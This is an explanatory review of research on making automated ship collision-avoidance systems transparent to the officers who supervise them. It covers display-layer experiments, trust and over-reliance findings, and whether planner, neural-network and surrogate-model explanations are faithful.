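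The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because it didn't account for outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intentions. Performance and stated trust rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not. According to Chen and colleagues, people with the fullest display were best at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. In classification tasks, explanations have rarely helped people do both.

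Seeing the agent's reasoning probably helped participants partly because they had information the agent had not used, so they could notice what it had missed. An officer who has seen the fishing boat's lamp can check the software's reasoning in a similar way, but one who hasn't seen the lamp has nothing to compare that reasoning with.

Mercado and colleagues added projections and uncertainty together, so we can't tell from their results which of the two helped. A follow-up by Stowers and colleagues separated them. People again performed best when the display showed everything, but they took longer to respond. They also found the display less usable once it included uncertainty, according to Bhaskara (2017) in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*.

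Uncertainty information made less difference in an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, whose participants monitored a robot carrying supplies for a squad of soldiers. Adding projections to the display helped people understand the robot's actions and predict its future state. Adding uncertainty information brought no further improvement. The better predictions are partly unsurprising, because the display had already shown people the robot's own predictions.

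In several later experiments, people accepted or rejected automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a more transparent display improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust, but showing the automation's confidence did not improve accuracy. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, high transparency helped people accept good advice more than medium transparency did, but it did not help them reject bad advice. Rejecting bad advice is the more important skill when the software proposes a turn towards a boat.

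Greater transparency also didn't prevent errors under time pressure. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds to decide instead of 25, even with the more transparent display. An officer in a crowded strait could face the same problem.

### When an extra detail did harm

Wright and colleagues found that adding one more piece of information could undo the benefit of an explanation. In their first experiment, 60 people (average age 21) recruited through a Florida university supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles. An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes over three missions, six of which were wrong suggestions. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer messages from their commander.

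One group of 20 received only the suggestions. A second group also received the reason for each, such as dense fog ahead. A third group received the suggestions, the reasons, and the age of the information behind them, such as one or six hours.

| Average per person | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
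| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Stated trust, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

Giving the reason cut over-reliance by about two-thirds, without a statistically significant rise in under-reliance. The reason probably made errors easier to find. The commander's messages sometimes reported that a hazard had cleared. Someone who knew that RoboLeader was avoiding fog could therefore reject the detour after reading that the fog had lifted.

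Adding the age of the information removed most of this benefit. A six-hour-old report of fog may or may not still be true, and people who couldn't tell may have deferred to the agent. This ambiguity is a better explanation than Wright and colleagues' suggestion that the extra detail began to overwhelm people. Neither the workload questionnaire nor the eye-tracking showed a higher workload in the third group, and its members felt, if anything, less rushed than those who received only the reason.

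The third group also answered questions about its surroundings better than the group that received only the reason, but it accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions. A display can therefore improve some parts of situation awareness while making decisions worse.

Stated trust was also a poor guide to how well people made decisions. The group that made the best decisions trusted RoboLeader least, although only its difference from the third group was statistically significant. The display that included the age of the information had the highest trust scores, so a company choosing by trust would have picked it.

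Ships' displays can contain similar ambiguities. An officer may not know how to interpret a label saying the tanker's AIS position is 40 seconds old. At 12 knots the tanker covers about 0.13 nautical miles in that time, so the screen could instead draw a zone extending that far around its last reported position. The officer could then see whether the delay matters for the turn.

In Wright and colleagues' second experiment, participants had information about both the original route and the proposed detour. Giving them reasons now had little effect on how often they accepted wrong suggestions, perhaps because they could compare the routes for themselves. Individual differences mattered more. People whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency to complacency did worse than others when they received reasons, but not when they received only the suggestions.

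### What the reviews found

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 studies of automation in safety-critical work, published between 2014 and the start of 2021. It groups them by what participants had to do.

In six studies, people evaluated a system's proposals. Three found that transparency helped people accept right proposals and reject wrong ones, and one found no such effect. None found that transparency increased workload. In one of the six, however, airline pilots checked the proposed plans less when the system was more transparent. They may have needed fewer checks to judge the plans well, or become complacent.

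In another five studies, people supervised automation and intervened when necessary, and transparency mostly helped them too. In the remaining six, people only monitored the automation, and the results showed no clear pattern. An officer watching the software make a turn is only monitoring until she sees a reason to intervene, so the evidence that transparency helps her is weaker for much of her watch.

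Where designers put the information may also matter. Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear power plant operators. In the first two, the displays showed what individual automatic controllers were doing, partly with markings next to the equipment. Operators responded faster to faults and reported less workload. In the third, an agent ran the whole plant and separate displays showed what it was doing. Operators with these displays detected fewer problems than operators without them.

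Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant. The third experiment also used a different kind of automation, which may explain the result instead. Still, the result is a reason to show a proposed turn on the radar or chart that an officer already watches, rather than on an extra monitor.

Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people without relevant expertise, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 participants. Van de Merwe and colleagues have since tested transparent collision-avoidance displays with navigators.

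The most favourable evidence comes from *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023). According to Pharmer and colleagues, it found that transparency produced a large improvement in accuracy, a medium one in speed, and better situation awareness. A large effect is conventionally about 0.8 standard deviations, which means that a random person using the more transparent display would outperform a random person using the less transparent one about 71% of the time.

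Transparency also made people depend on automation more, which could explain part of the gain in accuracy if the automation was usually right. Greater dependence can't explain every result, since participants in Mercado's and Wright's studies also rejected more wrong suggestions when they saw the agent's reasoning.

Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, is much more sceptical. Rajabiyazdi counts 81 studies in Sargent and colleagues' analysis, but found only 46 experiments that met stricter criteria, including random assignment, and even these differed so much that few could be compared. *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* reports one analysis of ten comparable studies, which could not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. Rajabiyazdi concludes that there is little evidence for transparency as a general design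 principle. An average across ten varied studies could still miss a benefit in particular tasks.

### Why transparency seems to help more than explanations

Sargent and colleagues found a large effect, whereas in Haag's meta-analysis of classification tasks, explanations added very little to an AI's prediction alone. Several differences between the two kinds of research could account for the gap.

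One possible reason transparent displays help is that they often provide new facts. Someone choosing between unmanned vehicles may learn from the display how much fuel each has or when it would arrive. In a typical classification task, by contrast, the person and the AI look at the same material, such as a beer review, and the explanation highlights words the person can already read. Wright and colleagues' results fit this account, since reasons helped when people knew little about the routes and did little when they knew more.

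In Rajabiyazdi's own experiment, 24 chemical engineering students used a machine-learning system to help them judge the condition of hydraulic components. The system showed how much each measurement had affected its result, the decision rules it had followed, or both. Rajabiyazdi likewise found no evidence that these explanations improved the students' performance, reliance, trust or workload.

The studies also used different baselines. Haag compared predictions with and without explanations, in tasks where people could usually see the case for themselves. In the vehicle experiments, the least transparent display sometimes gave people little to judge a plan by, which left more room for improvement. A ship's bridge already has a radar, a chart and a calculated CPA, so adding the software's reasons may help less than adding reasons to RoboLeader's bare suggestions did.

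Someone who watches camera feeds, answers messages and supervises a convoy has little time to check each suggestion, so a display that makes checking quicker is especially useful. It is less useful to someone judging one review at a time. In this respect, a busy navigation watch is more like supervising the convoy than judging reviews.

Publication bias may exaggerate the benefits of transparency. Studies that find an effect are more likely to reach journals, and van de Merwe and colleagues considered only peer-reviewed work, not technical reports. Rajabiyazdi found that some experimenters had reported their results selectively, but had not yet assessed publication bias or the quality of the studies. In Haag's analysis, explanations had a much smaller benefit in the studies at low risk of bias. If weak studies similarly inflate the results for transparency, the true benefit of transparency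 could be considerably smaller than Sargent and colleagues' average.

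## How can a collision-avoidance system explain a manoeuvre?

A display can explain a turn only if the software can supply the reasons, which depends on how the software chose the turn. Some systems compare possible manoeuvres using a formula that engineers wrote, so the reasons already exist as numbers. Others steer with neural networks, whose calculations are much harder to put into words.

### How a planner chooses a turn

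*Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*, by Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, describes a planner that maritime researchers now use widely. The planner considers 13 course changes, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard in steps of 15, and combines each with four engine settings: normal speed, slow ahead, stop and full reverse. This gives 52 candidate manoeuvres, including carrying on as before.

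For each candidate, the planner simulates where the ship would go, allowing for how it handles and for wind and current. The simplest version assumes that other vessels will keep their course and speed. The planner then works out a cost for each candidate, which Johansen and colleagues call its hazard, and picks the lowest. It repeats all this about every five seconds. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

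hazard = largest value of (C × R + K × V) + D + G

The planner takes the "largest value" over all the vessels it has detected and all the moments it has simulated. The letters stand for:

- C: how severe a collision would be, which grows with the square of the two vessels' relative speed.
- R: the risk of a collision.
- V: 1 if the ship would be breaking the head-on or crossing rule at that moment, and 0 if not. K is the penalty for breaking it.
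- D: the penalty for leaving the planned course or speed, or for changing the previous command.
- G: the penalty for going too close to the shore or shallow water.

With the settings that Johansen and colleagues suggest, the risk is:

R = (1 ÷ t) × (s ÷ d)⁴ if d is no more than s, and 0 otherwise

Here t is the time until the moment in question, d is the distance between the vessels at that moment, and s is a safe distance that the engineers choose. Dividing by t gives priority to dangers that are close in time, which the planner can predict more reliably. The fourth power penalises close passes very heavily. Without a turn, the container ship and the tanker would pass 0.2 miles apart, so if s is 2 miles, (s ÷ d)⁴ would be 10,000. With the 30-degree turn, they would pass 1.7 miles apart, and it would be about 2.

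The other penalties make the ship behave more like one with a human officer. The system penalises turns to port more than turns to starboard, in line with the COLREGs. The penalty for changing the previous command reduces weaving, which would confuse other vessels.

Engineers have to decide how much each penalty counts. Johansen and colleagues call these settings critically important and say that choosing them involves legal and ethical questions as well as technical ones.

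### Comparing the turn with an alternative

An officer can't read 52 sets of costs during a watch. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, reduce them to a sentence or two. They start from research showing that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. The answer is called a contrastive explanation. For example, the officer might ask why the container ship should turn 30 degrees to starboard instead of making a small turn to port and passing ahead of the tanker.

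Jose and colleagues use a version of the same planner with seven separate costs. They cover collision risk, rule compliance, deviation from the planned course and speed, and changes from the previous course and speed. For any track T:

total cost of T = f₁(T) + f₂(T) + … + f₇(T)

The chosen track, A, has the lowest total. To find an alternative, B, someone first picks a feature that a navigator might ask about, such as a port turn, a lower speed or a track closer to the original route. The software then finds the cheapest candidate with that feature. Next, it keeps only the costs on which the chosen track does better, and selects the one with the largest gain:

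F = every cost f for which f(A) is less than f(B)

reason = the cost in F with the largest f(B) − f(A)

Finally, the software translates the reason into terms a navigator would recognise. It expresses collision risk as a CPA, a rule penalty as a rule number, and a deviation as a change of course or speed, then inserts the result into a ready-made sentence.

The table applies the method to the crossing, with invented costs and with the seven costs merged into three.

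| | 30° to starboard (chosen) | 15° to port | 45° to starboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Breaking the rules | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Deviation | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 6 | 13 | 9 |

The chosen turn scores 7 better than the port turn on risk and 3 better on rules, but 3 worse on deviation. The software drops deviation, because the chosen turn does worse on it, and reports risk, where the gain is largest. The officer would read that the CPA is 1.7 miles instead of about 1.25.

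Jose and colleagues also run the simulation ahead of time, up to the point where the planner would first take the ship off its planned route, so the officer gets the explanation before the ship starts to turn.

### What the comparison leaves out

The method gives only reasons that favour the system's choice. Since the chosen track has the lowest total cost, it must do better on at least one cost than any track with a higher total, so the software can always find a reason to support it. The message about the port turn leaves out that this turn would stay closer to the route. An officer could partly work this out from Jose and colleagues' display, which also lists the course and speed of each track. A fuller message could add the strongest point in favour of the alternative.

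The message also leaves out the crossing rule, which says that a vessel that has to give way should avoid passing ahead of the other if it can. The port turn would take the container ship ahead of the tanker. Many officers would probably find that more persuasive than an extra half-mile. If the engineers had made the penalty for breaking rules three times as large, the gain on rules would be 9 instead of 3, and the message would give the crossing rule as the reason for the same turn.

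An explanation can also leave out other traffic. In Johansen and colleagues' formula, the collision term comes only from the most hazardous vessel at the most hazardous moment. A second ship that would pass almost as close as the tanker would add nothing to that term, so an explanation based on it wouldn't include the second ship.

More seriously, the method can't reveal a vessel that the sensors missed. The 30-degree turn points the container ship at the wooden fishing boat, while a 45-degree turn would clear the boat by about half a mile. But the software hasn't detected the boat, so the boat doesn't affect the cost of either turn. If the officer asked why the ship shouldn't turn 45 degrees, she would read only that 30 degrees keeps it closer to its course. This is true, but it would discourage her from choosing the safer turn.

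### What four officers made of it

Jose and colleagues showed these explanations to four experienced mariners who held, or had held, senior deck officers' certificates. Each watched videos of four simulated encounters, two with one other vessel and two with several, and accepted or declined the system's proposed manoeuvre. The display showed the proposed track, the original route and one alternative, with explanations comparing them. It drew on layers of transparency that van de Merwe and colleagues had tested on navigators.

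All four officers accepted the proposals in the first two trials. Three declined the third, in which two vessels were approaching head-on, and one declined the fourth. Those who declined the third wanted to contact the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that departed from the COLREGs. The display already showed such a manoeuvre as the alternative, with an explanation of why the system had not proposed it. But the planner doesn't communicate with other vessels, so the explanation couldn't account for what they might agree to by radio, and the officers may have understood it and still had a better plan.

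The officers generally rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, but were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to make decisions. Jose and colleagues suggest this may be because the display lacked the electronic chart, radar plotting tools and camera view that navigators normally have.

One officer ignored the explanation in the first trial because the drawn track was clear enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times in complicated traffic. Jose and colleagues also report that the explanations added to workload, but the evidence is weak. They asked the officers how explanations affected the ability to react quickly, but let them pause and rewind the video and did not measure how long they would take on a real watch.

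The officers disagreed about when explanations should appear. Jose and colleagues suggest giving them on request, although an officer who trusts the system too much may never ask. Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative manoeuvre for comparison themselves. One saw little point in comparing a turn with slowing down, because ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision. Another thought comparisons would matter more on large ships, which respond slowly; the simulated vessel was an 8-metre boat capable of 34 knots.

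Jose and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations are "an effective and satisfactory method", but the study can't show that they are effective. Every officer had explanations in every trial, so their decisions couldn't be compared with decisions made without explanations. The simulation also gave the system the exact positions of other vessels, which ruled out errors like missing the fishing boat. The study's main value is in the officers' comments, which can help designers decide what to test next.

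### Whether the explanation matches the calculation

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the calculation that produced the action. Jose and colleagues' explanations are faithful because their reasons come directly from the costs the planner used. A faithful explanation can still be incomplete, and the turn it explains can still be unsafe.

Systems that apply written rules can also give faithful explanations. In *Logic Programming for Developing an Interactive Explainable Naval Decision Support System*, El-Mihoub, Tholen and colleagues encoded the COLREGs encounter rules in the programming language Prolog. Their software records facts about two ships, such as which side each is on, and infers from them which ship must give way. It then turns the same facts into sentences, and the user can explore "what if" versions of the encounter.

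Even then, an explanation can misreport sound reasoning. In one of the paper's sample explanations, the recorded facts put the ship on the other vessel's port side, so the advice to give way is right. But the accompanying sentence puts the other vessel on the ship's port side, in which case the crossing rule would require the ship to stand on. An officer who knew the rules might reject good advice because of this error.

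### Risk values from a neural network

Faithfulness is harder to achieve when a neural network steers, because nobody wrote down the reasons for its choices. In *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024) trained such a system by trial and error in simulated traffic with up to six other ships. Training rewarded it for heading towards its destination and penalised it when another ship entered a zone around it.

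The system has two parts. An "actor" network sets the rudder. A "critic" network estimates the rewards and penalties that will follow, and its estimates guide the actor's training. Critics usually produce one overall value, but Yoshioka and Hashimoto split theirs into a value for the destination and one for each ship:

overall value = value for destination + value for ship 1 + value for ship 2 + …

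The critic gives lower values to ships it estimates to be more dangerous. A display could colour each ship by its value, so that the officer could see at a glance that the tanker was the problem. She wouldn't learn which rule applied, because the rewards depend on distance and direction, not on the COLREGs.

Seeing a ship as dangerous isn't the same as turning because of it. Yoshioka and Hashimoto therefore gave the actor an attention mechanism, which assigns each ship a share of influence over the rudder. The shares always add up to 1, so a harmless ship can receive nearly all the attention once the dangerous ones have passed. To correct for this, they multiply the two numbers:

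intention for a ship = value for that ship × attention to that ship

In an invented example, a tanker with a value of −8 and 70% of the attention scores −5.6, while a harmless ship with a value of −0.1 scores only −0.1 even with all the attention.

A later poster, *説明可能な避航操船AIの開発* (Yoshioka), replaces each ship's value with the difference between its value under the chosen rudder angle and its value under the worst possible angle. This difference measures how much the action helps with each ship. In the poster's example, the system detects danger from both a ship crossing from the right and an oncoming ship. Based on the scores, it seems to turn right mainly to avoid the crossing ship.

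These scores may still not be faithful, because the danger values come from the critic, while the actor sets the rudder and may have learned something slightly different. Yoshioka and Hashimoto acknowledge that readings based on the critic's values may not match the system's real intentions. When they compared two ways of reading those intentions in the same encounter, the results were similar about ten minutes in but differed for much of the time before that.

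They plan to have mariners evaluate the scores. Mariners can judge whether an explanation makes sense, but a sensible explanation may not be the actual reason for the turn. A more direct test would be to remove the tanker from the network's input and see whether the ship still turns. If it did, the tanker would not have been the reason. Yoshioka and Hashimoto consider methods that repeatedly alter the input too slow for real-time use, but researchers could run such tests in advance.

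The experiments were computer simulations with no human participants, so they measured neither trust nor human error. The work still became known for results on both after Osaka Metropolitan University issued a press release, *Explainable AI for ship navigation raises trust, decreases human error* (2025), when the journal version appeared in 2025. In the release, Hashimoto says only "I think we can earn the trust of maritime workers". The next day, the trade publication MarineLink used a more accurate headline, *Explainable AI for Autonomous Ship Navigation Aims to Increase Trust* (2025).

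### A simpler model beside the real one

Engineers can also train a simpler model to imitate the neural network, without changing the network itself. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, did this for a network that had learned to dock a vessel in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. The network uses the vessel's speed, heading, and distance from the berth and the nearest obstacle to control the force of three thrusters and the angle of two of them.

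The simpler model, known as a surrogate, is a linear model tree. It sorts each situation through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the berth is more than a certain distance away. Each series ends in a simple formula that multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results. The surrogate runs alongside the network and shows how much each input contributed:

importance of an input = (weight × input) ÷ sum of the sizes of all such products

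Suppose the products are 6 for distance to an obstacle, −3 for speed and 1 for heading. Their absolute values add up to 10, so distance to the obstacle has an importance of 60%, speed −30% and heading 10%. For seafarers, Gjærum and colleagues drop the signs and combine the inputs into four bars: distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading. They warn that a long velocity bar means speed mattered to the decision, not that the vessel is going fast. They had not yet tested the display on seafarers.

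The explanation describes the surrogate, so it is useful only if the surrogate behaves like the network. On average, the best tree's commands differed from the network's by about 1% to 2% of each control's range. An older type of tree differed by about 4% to 8%.

Small average errors can hide large ones in difficult situations. Gjærum and colleagues let the trees steer the vessel from a starting point where it had to pass close to the harbour's edge. The network docked successfully, but all three trees failed. In an earlier paper, *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022), the tree failed about 3% more often than the network. These failures may make the explanations look worse than they are, because small errors build up when a tree steers, whereas a tree that only explains starts from the vessel's real position each time.

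A surrogate tree can match every command the network gives and still explain those commands incorrectly. As a vessel nears the quay, its distances to the berth and to the nearest obstacle shrink together. The network might slow the vessel because of the obstacle, while the tree attributes the same command to the berth. The trees' explanations also leave out the yes-or-no questions that led to the formula, although those questions affect the output.

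Gjærum and colleagues point out that a tree could replace the network if it became accurate enough. Its explanations would then describe the model that was actually steering. Their trees weren't accurate enough for that, and even the smallest had 100 different formulas, too many for anyone to take in as a whole.

### Asking the ship

A conversational interface lets people ask their own questions. The best-developed maritime example is for people outside the ship's own operation. In *Automation Transparency For Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Through Conversational User Interfaces*, Hodne and Skåden (2022) note that crews often settle ambiguous encounters by radio, which the autonomous prototypes of the time couldn't use. Three of the officers in Jose and colleagues' study wanted to settle such encounters by radio.

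Hodne and Skåden gave the language model GPT-3 written descriptions of an autonomous ship's surroundings. Officers on other ships and the shore stations that monitor traffic could then ask it about the ship's status, decisions and plans. Nine ship officers and traffic operators tried it in scenarios adapted from real accidents, including the collision between the Scot Carrier and the Karin Høj. The results suggested that they felt aware of what the ship was doing. This is weaker evidence than a test like SAGAT would give, because SAGAT checks whether people's understanding is correct. In *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships*, Hodne, Skåden and colleagues also aim to relieve the ship's human operators of radio conversations.

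Language models make faithfulness a bigger problem because they can produce a plausible reason for almost any manoeuvre. A model given only data on the ship's surroundings could explain the container ship's turn by citing the crossing rule, even if the planner chose the turn mainly to avoid shallow water. The problem remains even if the language model makes the decision. *Navigation-GPT* (2025) uses one as the control centre of a navigation system that recommends manoeuvres. If such a model then explains its recommendation, the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached that recommendation.

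A safer design would restrict the language model to describing what the planner has recorded, such as its costs and the tracks it rejected. The officer could then ask about any alternative, as most of Jose and colleagues' participants wanted. She could also ask what the system had detected along the new heading. If it recorded where waves were obscuring the radar, it could report that it had detected no vessels there but might have missed a small boat.

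## Does more information help navigators supervise automated collision avoidance?

Navigators understand a collision-avoidance system better when its display shows more of its reasoning, but they take longer to read the display. It is much less clear whether they also get better at stopping a bad manoeuvre. Few experiments have put trained or trainee navigators in front of such displays, and the largest tested their understanding but not whether they would have intervened. A search of three databases up to September 2023 found only 22 publications on making AI decisions transparent on autonomous ships, and more than half dealt with design strategies.

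### From watchkeeping to a display

The largest experiment grew out of observations on conventional bridges. For the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, Koen van de Merwe watched and interviewed 11 navigators at work, then carried out a goal-directed task analysis. In this method, the analyst identifies a person's goal, the decisions it involves, and the information each decision requires. In the crossing, the officer's goal is to pass the tanker safely. One of her decisions is which ship gives way, for which she needs to know the tanker's bearing and heading and whether anything restricts its movements.

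The analysis also drew on the COLREGs, procedures and case studies (van de Merwe, 2023, *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*). It covered ordinary navigation and then supervision. A supervisor needs much of the same information as an officer who steers, but also has to know how the software has interpreted it. If the software has mistaken the tanker for a ship at anchor, the correct bearing on the screen won't reveal the error.

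A task analysis gives designers a list of everything a supervisor might need, but it doesn't tell them how much to show at once. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance*, sorted the list using the four-stage model of automation. The same team then had to choose which stage to show first. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), they reasoned that a supervisor wants to know first whether the system can avoid the collision at all. They therefore began with the system's decision and worked backwards to its analysis and then its inputs. Each layer adds to the one before:

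| Layer | What it adds to the radar picture | In the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The planned track for the next 18 minutes, whether the ship will give way, and its present and next actions | A line bending 30 degrees to starboard, marked as giving way |
| Analysis | The most dangerous vessel in red, others that matter to the manoeuvre in orange, the type of encounter, and where the ship has room to turn | The tanker in red, marked as crossing |
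| Inputs | A green circle around every detected vessel, its type, and the state of the sensors | Circles around the vessels detected, but none around the wooden fishing boat |

Suppose the officer has seen the fishing boat's lamp. With the decision layer alone, she could see that the planned track runs straight over the boat's position, but she couldn't tell whether the software had missed the boat or had detected it and planned to turn again later. The missing green circle would show her that the software had missed it, but the layer with the circles, which would best expose a missed vessel, is the last to appear in this design. The analysis layer might even mislead her, because the software would mark the water around the boat as free for manoeuvring.

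### Thirty-four navigators

The team needed believable traffic to test the layers, so a navigator with five years' experience built 70 situations in a desktop simulator, including crossings, head-on meetings, overtakings and encounters with no risk of collision. Two other licensed navigators spent a day and a half checking whether each situation involved a risk of collision and which ship should give way, and rating how realistic, complex and likely it was.

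In the simple situations, the ship could turn either way. In the complex ones, an obstacle such as a buoy or another vessel ruled out some manoeuvres, but the ship was never in conflict with more than one vessel at a time. Van de Merwe and colleagues also left out bad weather and technical failures, so even the complex situations were less demanding than a strait with five encounters developing at once.

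Two other navigators, with 5 and 19 years' experience, then tried the layers on five of the situations and talked through what they saw. The researchers asked them how they expected the system to resolve each encounter, not how they would resolve it themselves.

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 34 navigators interpreted information from an automated collision avoidance system in 16 traffic situations, at two levels of complexity. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

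More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic reduced awareness and increased workload and reading time at every level of transparency, except that transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on level 2 awareness (understanding). Navigators with a transparent display could follow the system's reasoning even when the traffic limited its choices.

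This is the best evidence that such displays help at sea, since the participants were navigators doing a task from their own work. Some of the gain in awareness is to be expected, though. If a display marks a tanker in red, more people will know that the software has classified it as dangerous. Supervising the software also requires making good decisions, as well as understanding it. In Wright and colleagues' convoy experiment, an extra detail on the display improved people's awareness but made their decisions worse.

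When the display included the system's reasoning, navigators took longer to understand its decisions and planned actions, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to take care in time-critical work. An extra ten seconds of reading would hardly matter in the crossing, but a supervisor ashore who had to attend to three ships in the same minute would lose 30 seconds of it to reading.

The experiment doesn't show whether the navigators trusted the system more, because it measured only awareness, workload and task performance. The navigators had to interpret the display, not choose between accepting a turn and stopping it. A navigator who understands the plan better might trust it more or might see what is wrong with it.

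### A line on a chart

Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, started with as little information as possible. Their seven participants were final-year deck-officer students, each with at least two years at sea. They worked on a full simulated bridge with radar, two electronic charts and a 120-degree view from the windows.

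The researchers asked the students to imagine they were in a remote operations centre, in charge of eight ships steered by AI. When a ship flagged a situation for a person to check, the student went to the bridge and saw a proposed route drawn as a dotted red line on one of the charts. The student had at least 60 seconds before the ship needed to manoeuvre. The autopilot would follow the line unless the student intervened.

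An experienced navigator had drawn the routes in advance without the students' knowledge, and no AI was involved. In four of the eight scenarios, the route was deliberately sub-optimal, though it would not have caused a collision. After all eight scenarios, the students marked their opinions on lines, and the researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0% to 100%.

| Question about the system | Average | Lowest | Highest |
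|---|---|---|---|
| How trustworthy it was | 58% | 32% | 71% |
| How reliable it was | 61% | 19% | 98% |
| How comfortable they would be relying on it for critical decisions | 44% | 16% | 75% |
| How easy it was to see how it reached its suggestions | 59% | 21% | 78% |
| How well they understood the way it built its picture of the traffic | 40% | 11% | 69% |

The study measured trust, but only with single questions at the end, and the answers depended on the wording. One student rated the system 64% trustworthy but rated their comfort in relying on it for critical decisions at 16%. Lee and See's definition of trust includes vulnerability, which a question about critical decisions brings in but a general question about trustworthiness may not.

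The 44% trust rating is a mark near the middle of a line, not an estimate of how often the system is right. It therefore can't be compared directly with how often the system gave good advice, although Madsen and colleagues thought it was surprisingly high for a system that gave poor advice half the time. The students also gave only one rating for all eight scenarios, so it doesn't show whether their trust fell when the route was poor and recovered when it was good.

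In simple encounters, most of the students thought they could understand the route from the line alone, because they could look at the traffic and recall the rule. Five of the seven said this became much harder when the system had to account for more than one ship. In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard, and the students thought the route would take them to port and ahead of both, but it passed behind the first ship, then turned to port to leave more room for the second. They misread the route even though they could see all of it, because a line on a chart doesn't show where the other ships will be when their own ship reaches each point.

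All seven students asked for a function that would run the situation forward in time. Four wanted to know which rules the system was applying and why it had chosen the manoeuvre, and two asked for several manoeuvres in order of preference. Only three wanted the system to mark the vessels it had taken into account, although this was the one requested feature that would reveal the missing fishing boat.

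### Stepping in when it is needed

Questionnaires can't show whether the students intervened at the right times. The simulator runs could, because three experts had assessed the scenarios independently. The method requires researchers to drop any scenario on which the experts disagree about whether to step in. It then gives two scores:

- Sensitivity = runs where the person intervened in time when this was needed ÷ all runs where it was needed.
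- Specificity = runs where the person left a sound plan alone ÷ all runs where the plan was sound.

Low sensitivity suggests over-reliance, and low specificity suggests under-reliance. The scores resemble Schemmer and colleagues' measures but don't require the person to make a decision before seeing the advice, so they suit software that steers unless someone stops it. However, they don't show what the person would have done alone.

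Seven students each supervised eight scenarios, for a total of 56 runs, half of which called for an intervention. Two students with the same training and the same display performed very differently. One intervened in seven scenarios, catching all four poor routes but also overriding three of the four sound ones, for a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.25. The other intervened only twice, and so must have accepted at least two poor routes.

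The students did well in simple traffic but worse in complicated traffic. In one scenario, a ferry gave way to a large cruise ship although the rules required it to keep its course and speed. The system's plan was sound, but five of the seven students overrode it. Two of those interventions brought the ships into a close-quarters situation, and the students didn't realise it even afterwards. Taking over is therefore not always safe, especially for someone who has had only a minute or two to understand the traffic.

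The interviews also showed that overrides are a poor measure of distrust. Several students who intervened unnecessarily agreed with the system's manoeuvre but said they had wanted to carry it out sooner. A button to approve a turn and start it immediately would have distinguished them from the students who thought the plan was wrong.

The students' ratings of how well they understood the system's reasoning were not clearly related to how often they made the right decision. Seven students are too few to rule out a relationship, but the result is a reason not to judge a display by asking users whether they understood it. Every student saw the same bare line, so the experiment couldn't show whether a fuller display would have helped.

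### Showing the future

In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) developed display layers made up of labels, diagrams and simulations, and tested them in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators. They measured situation awareness with the SAGAT test and asked participants how satisfied they were.

The participants preferred the layers that supported level 3 awareness (projection), which fits the earlier students' unanimous request to run the traffic forward. But the layers did not improve awareness evenly across the three levels, and Madsen and colleagues observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. They suggest that designers need to balance the amount of information against how much people can take in.

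Madsen's own summary of the research is more favourable. *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (Madsen, 2024), the slides for a talk, lists better performance with transparency layers and improved level 3 situation awareness, which is the ability to predict what will happen next. It also names the system's projection as the most important element. Both accounts can be true if the layers helped people predict how the traffic would move but did less to help them perceive or understand it.

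The passivity is harder to interpret. It would be over-reliance if the plan were bad, but being more passive would have helped the students who needlessly took over from a good plan.

Passivity is a particular concern when the display shows the future, because the projection includes only the vessels that the software has detected. In the crossing, an animation would show the container ship turning and the tanker passing 1.7 miles away in otherwise open water, with no sign of the fishing boat. Watching the manoeuvre succeed before it begins may reassure the officer more than any sentence about the crossing rule. People's preference for these layers doesn't make them safer. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, the people who liked the AI most tended to do worse when it was wrong.

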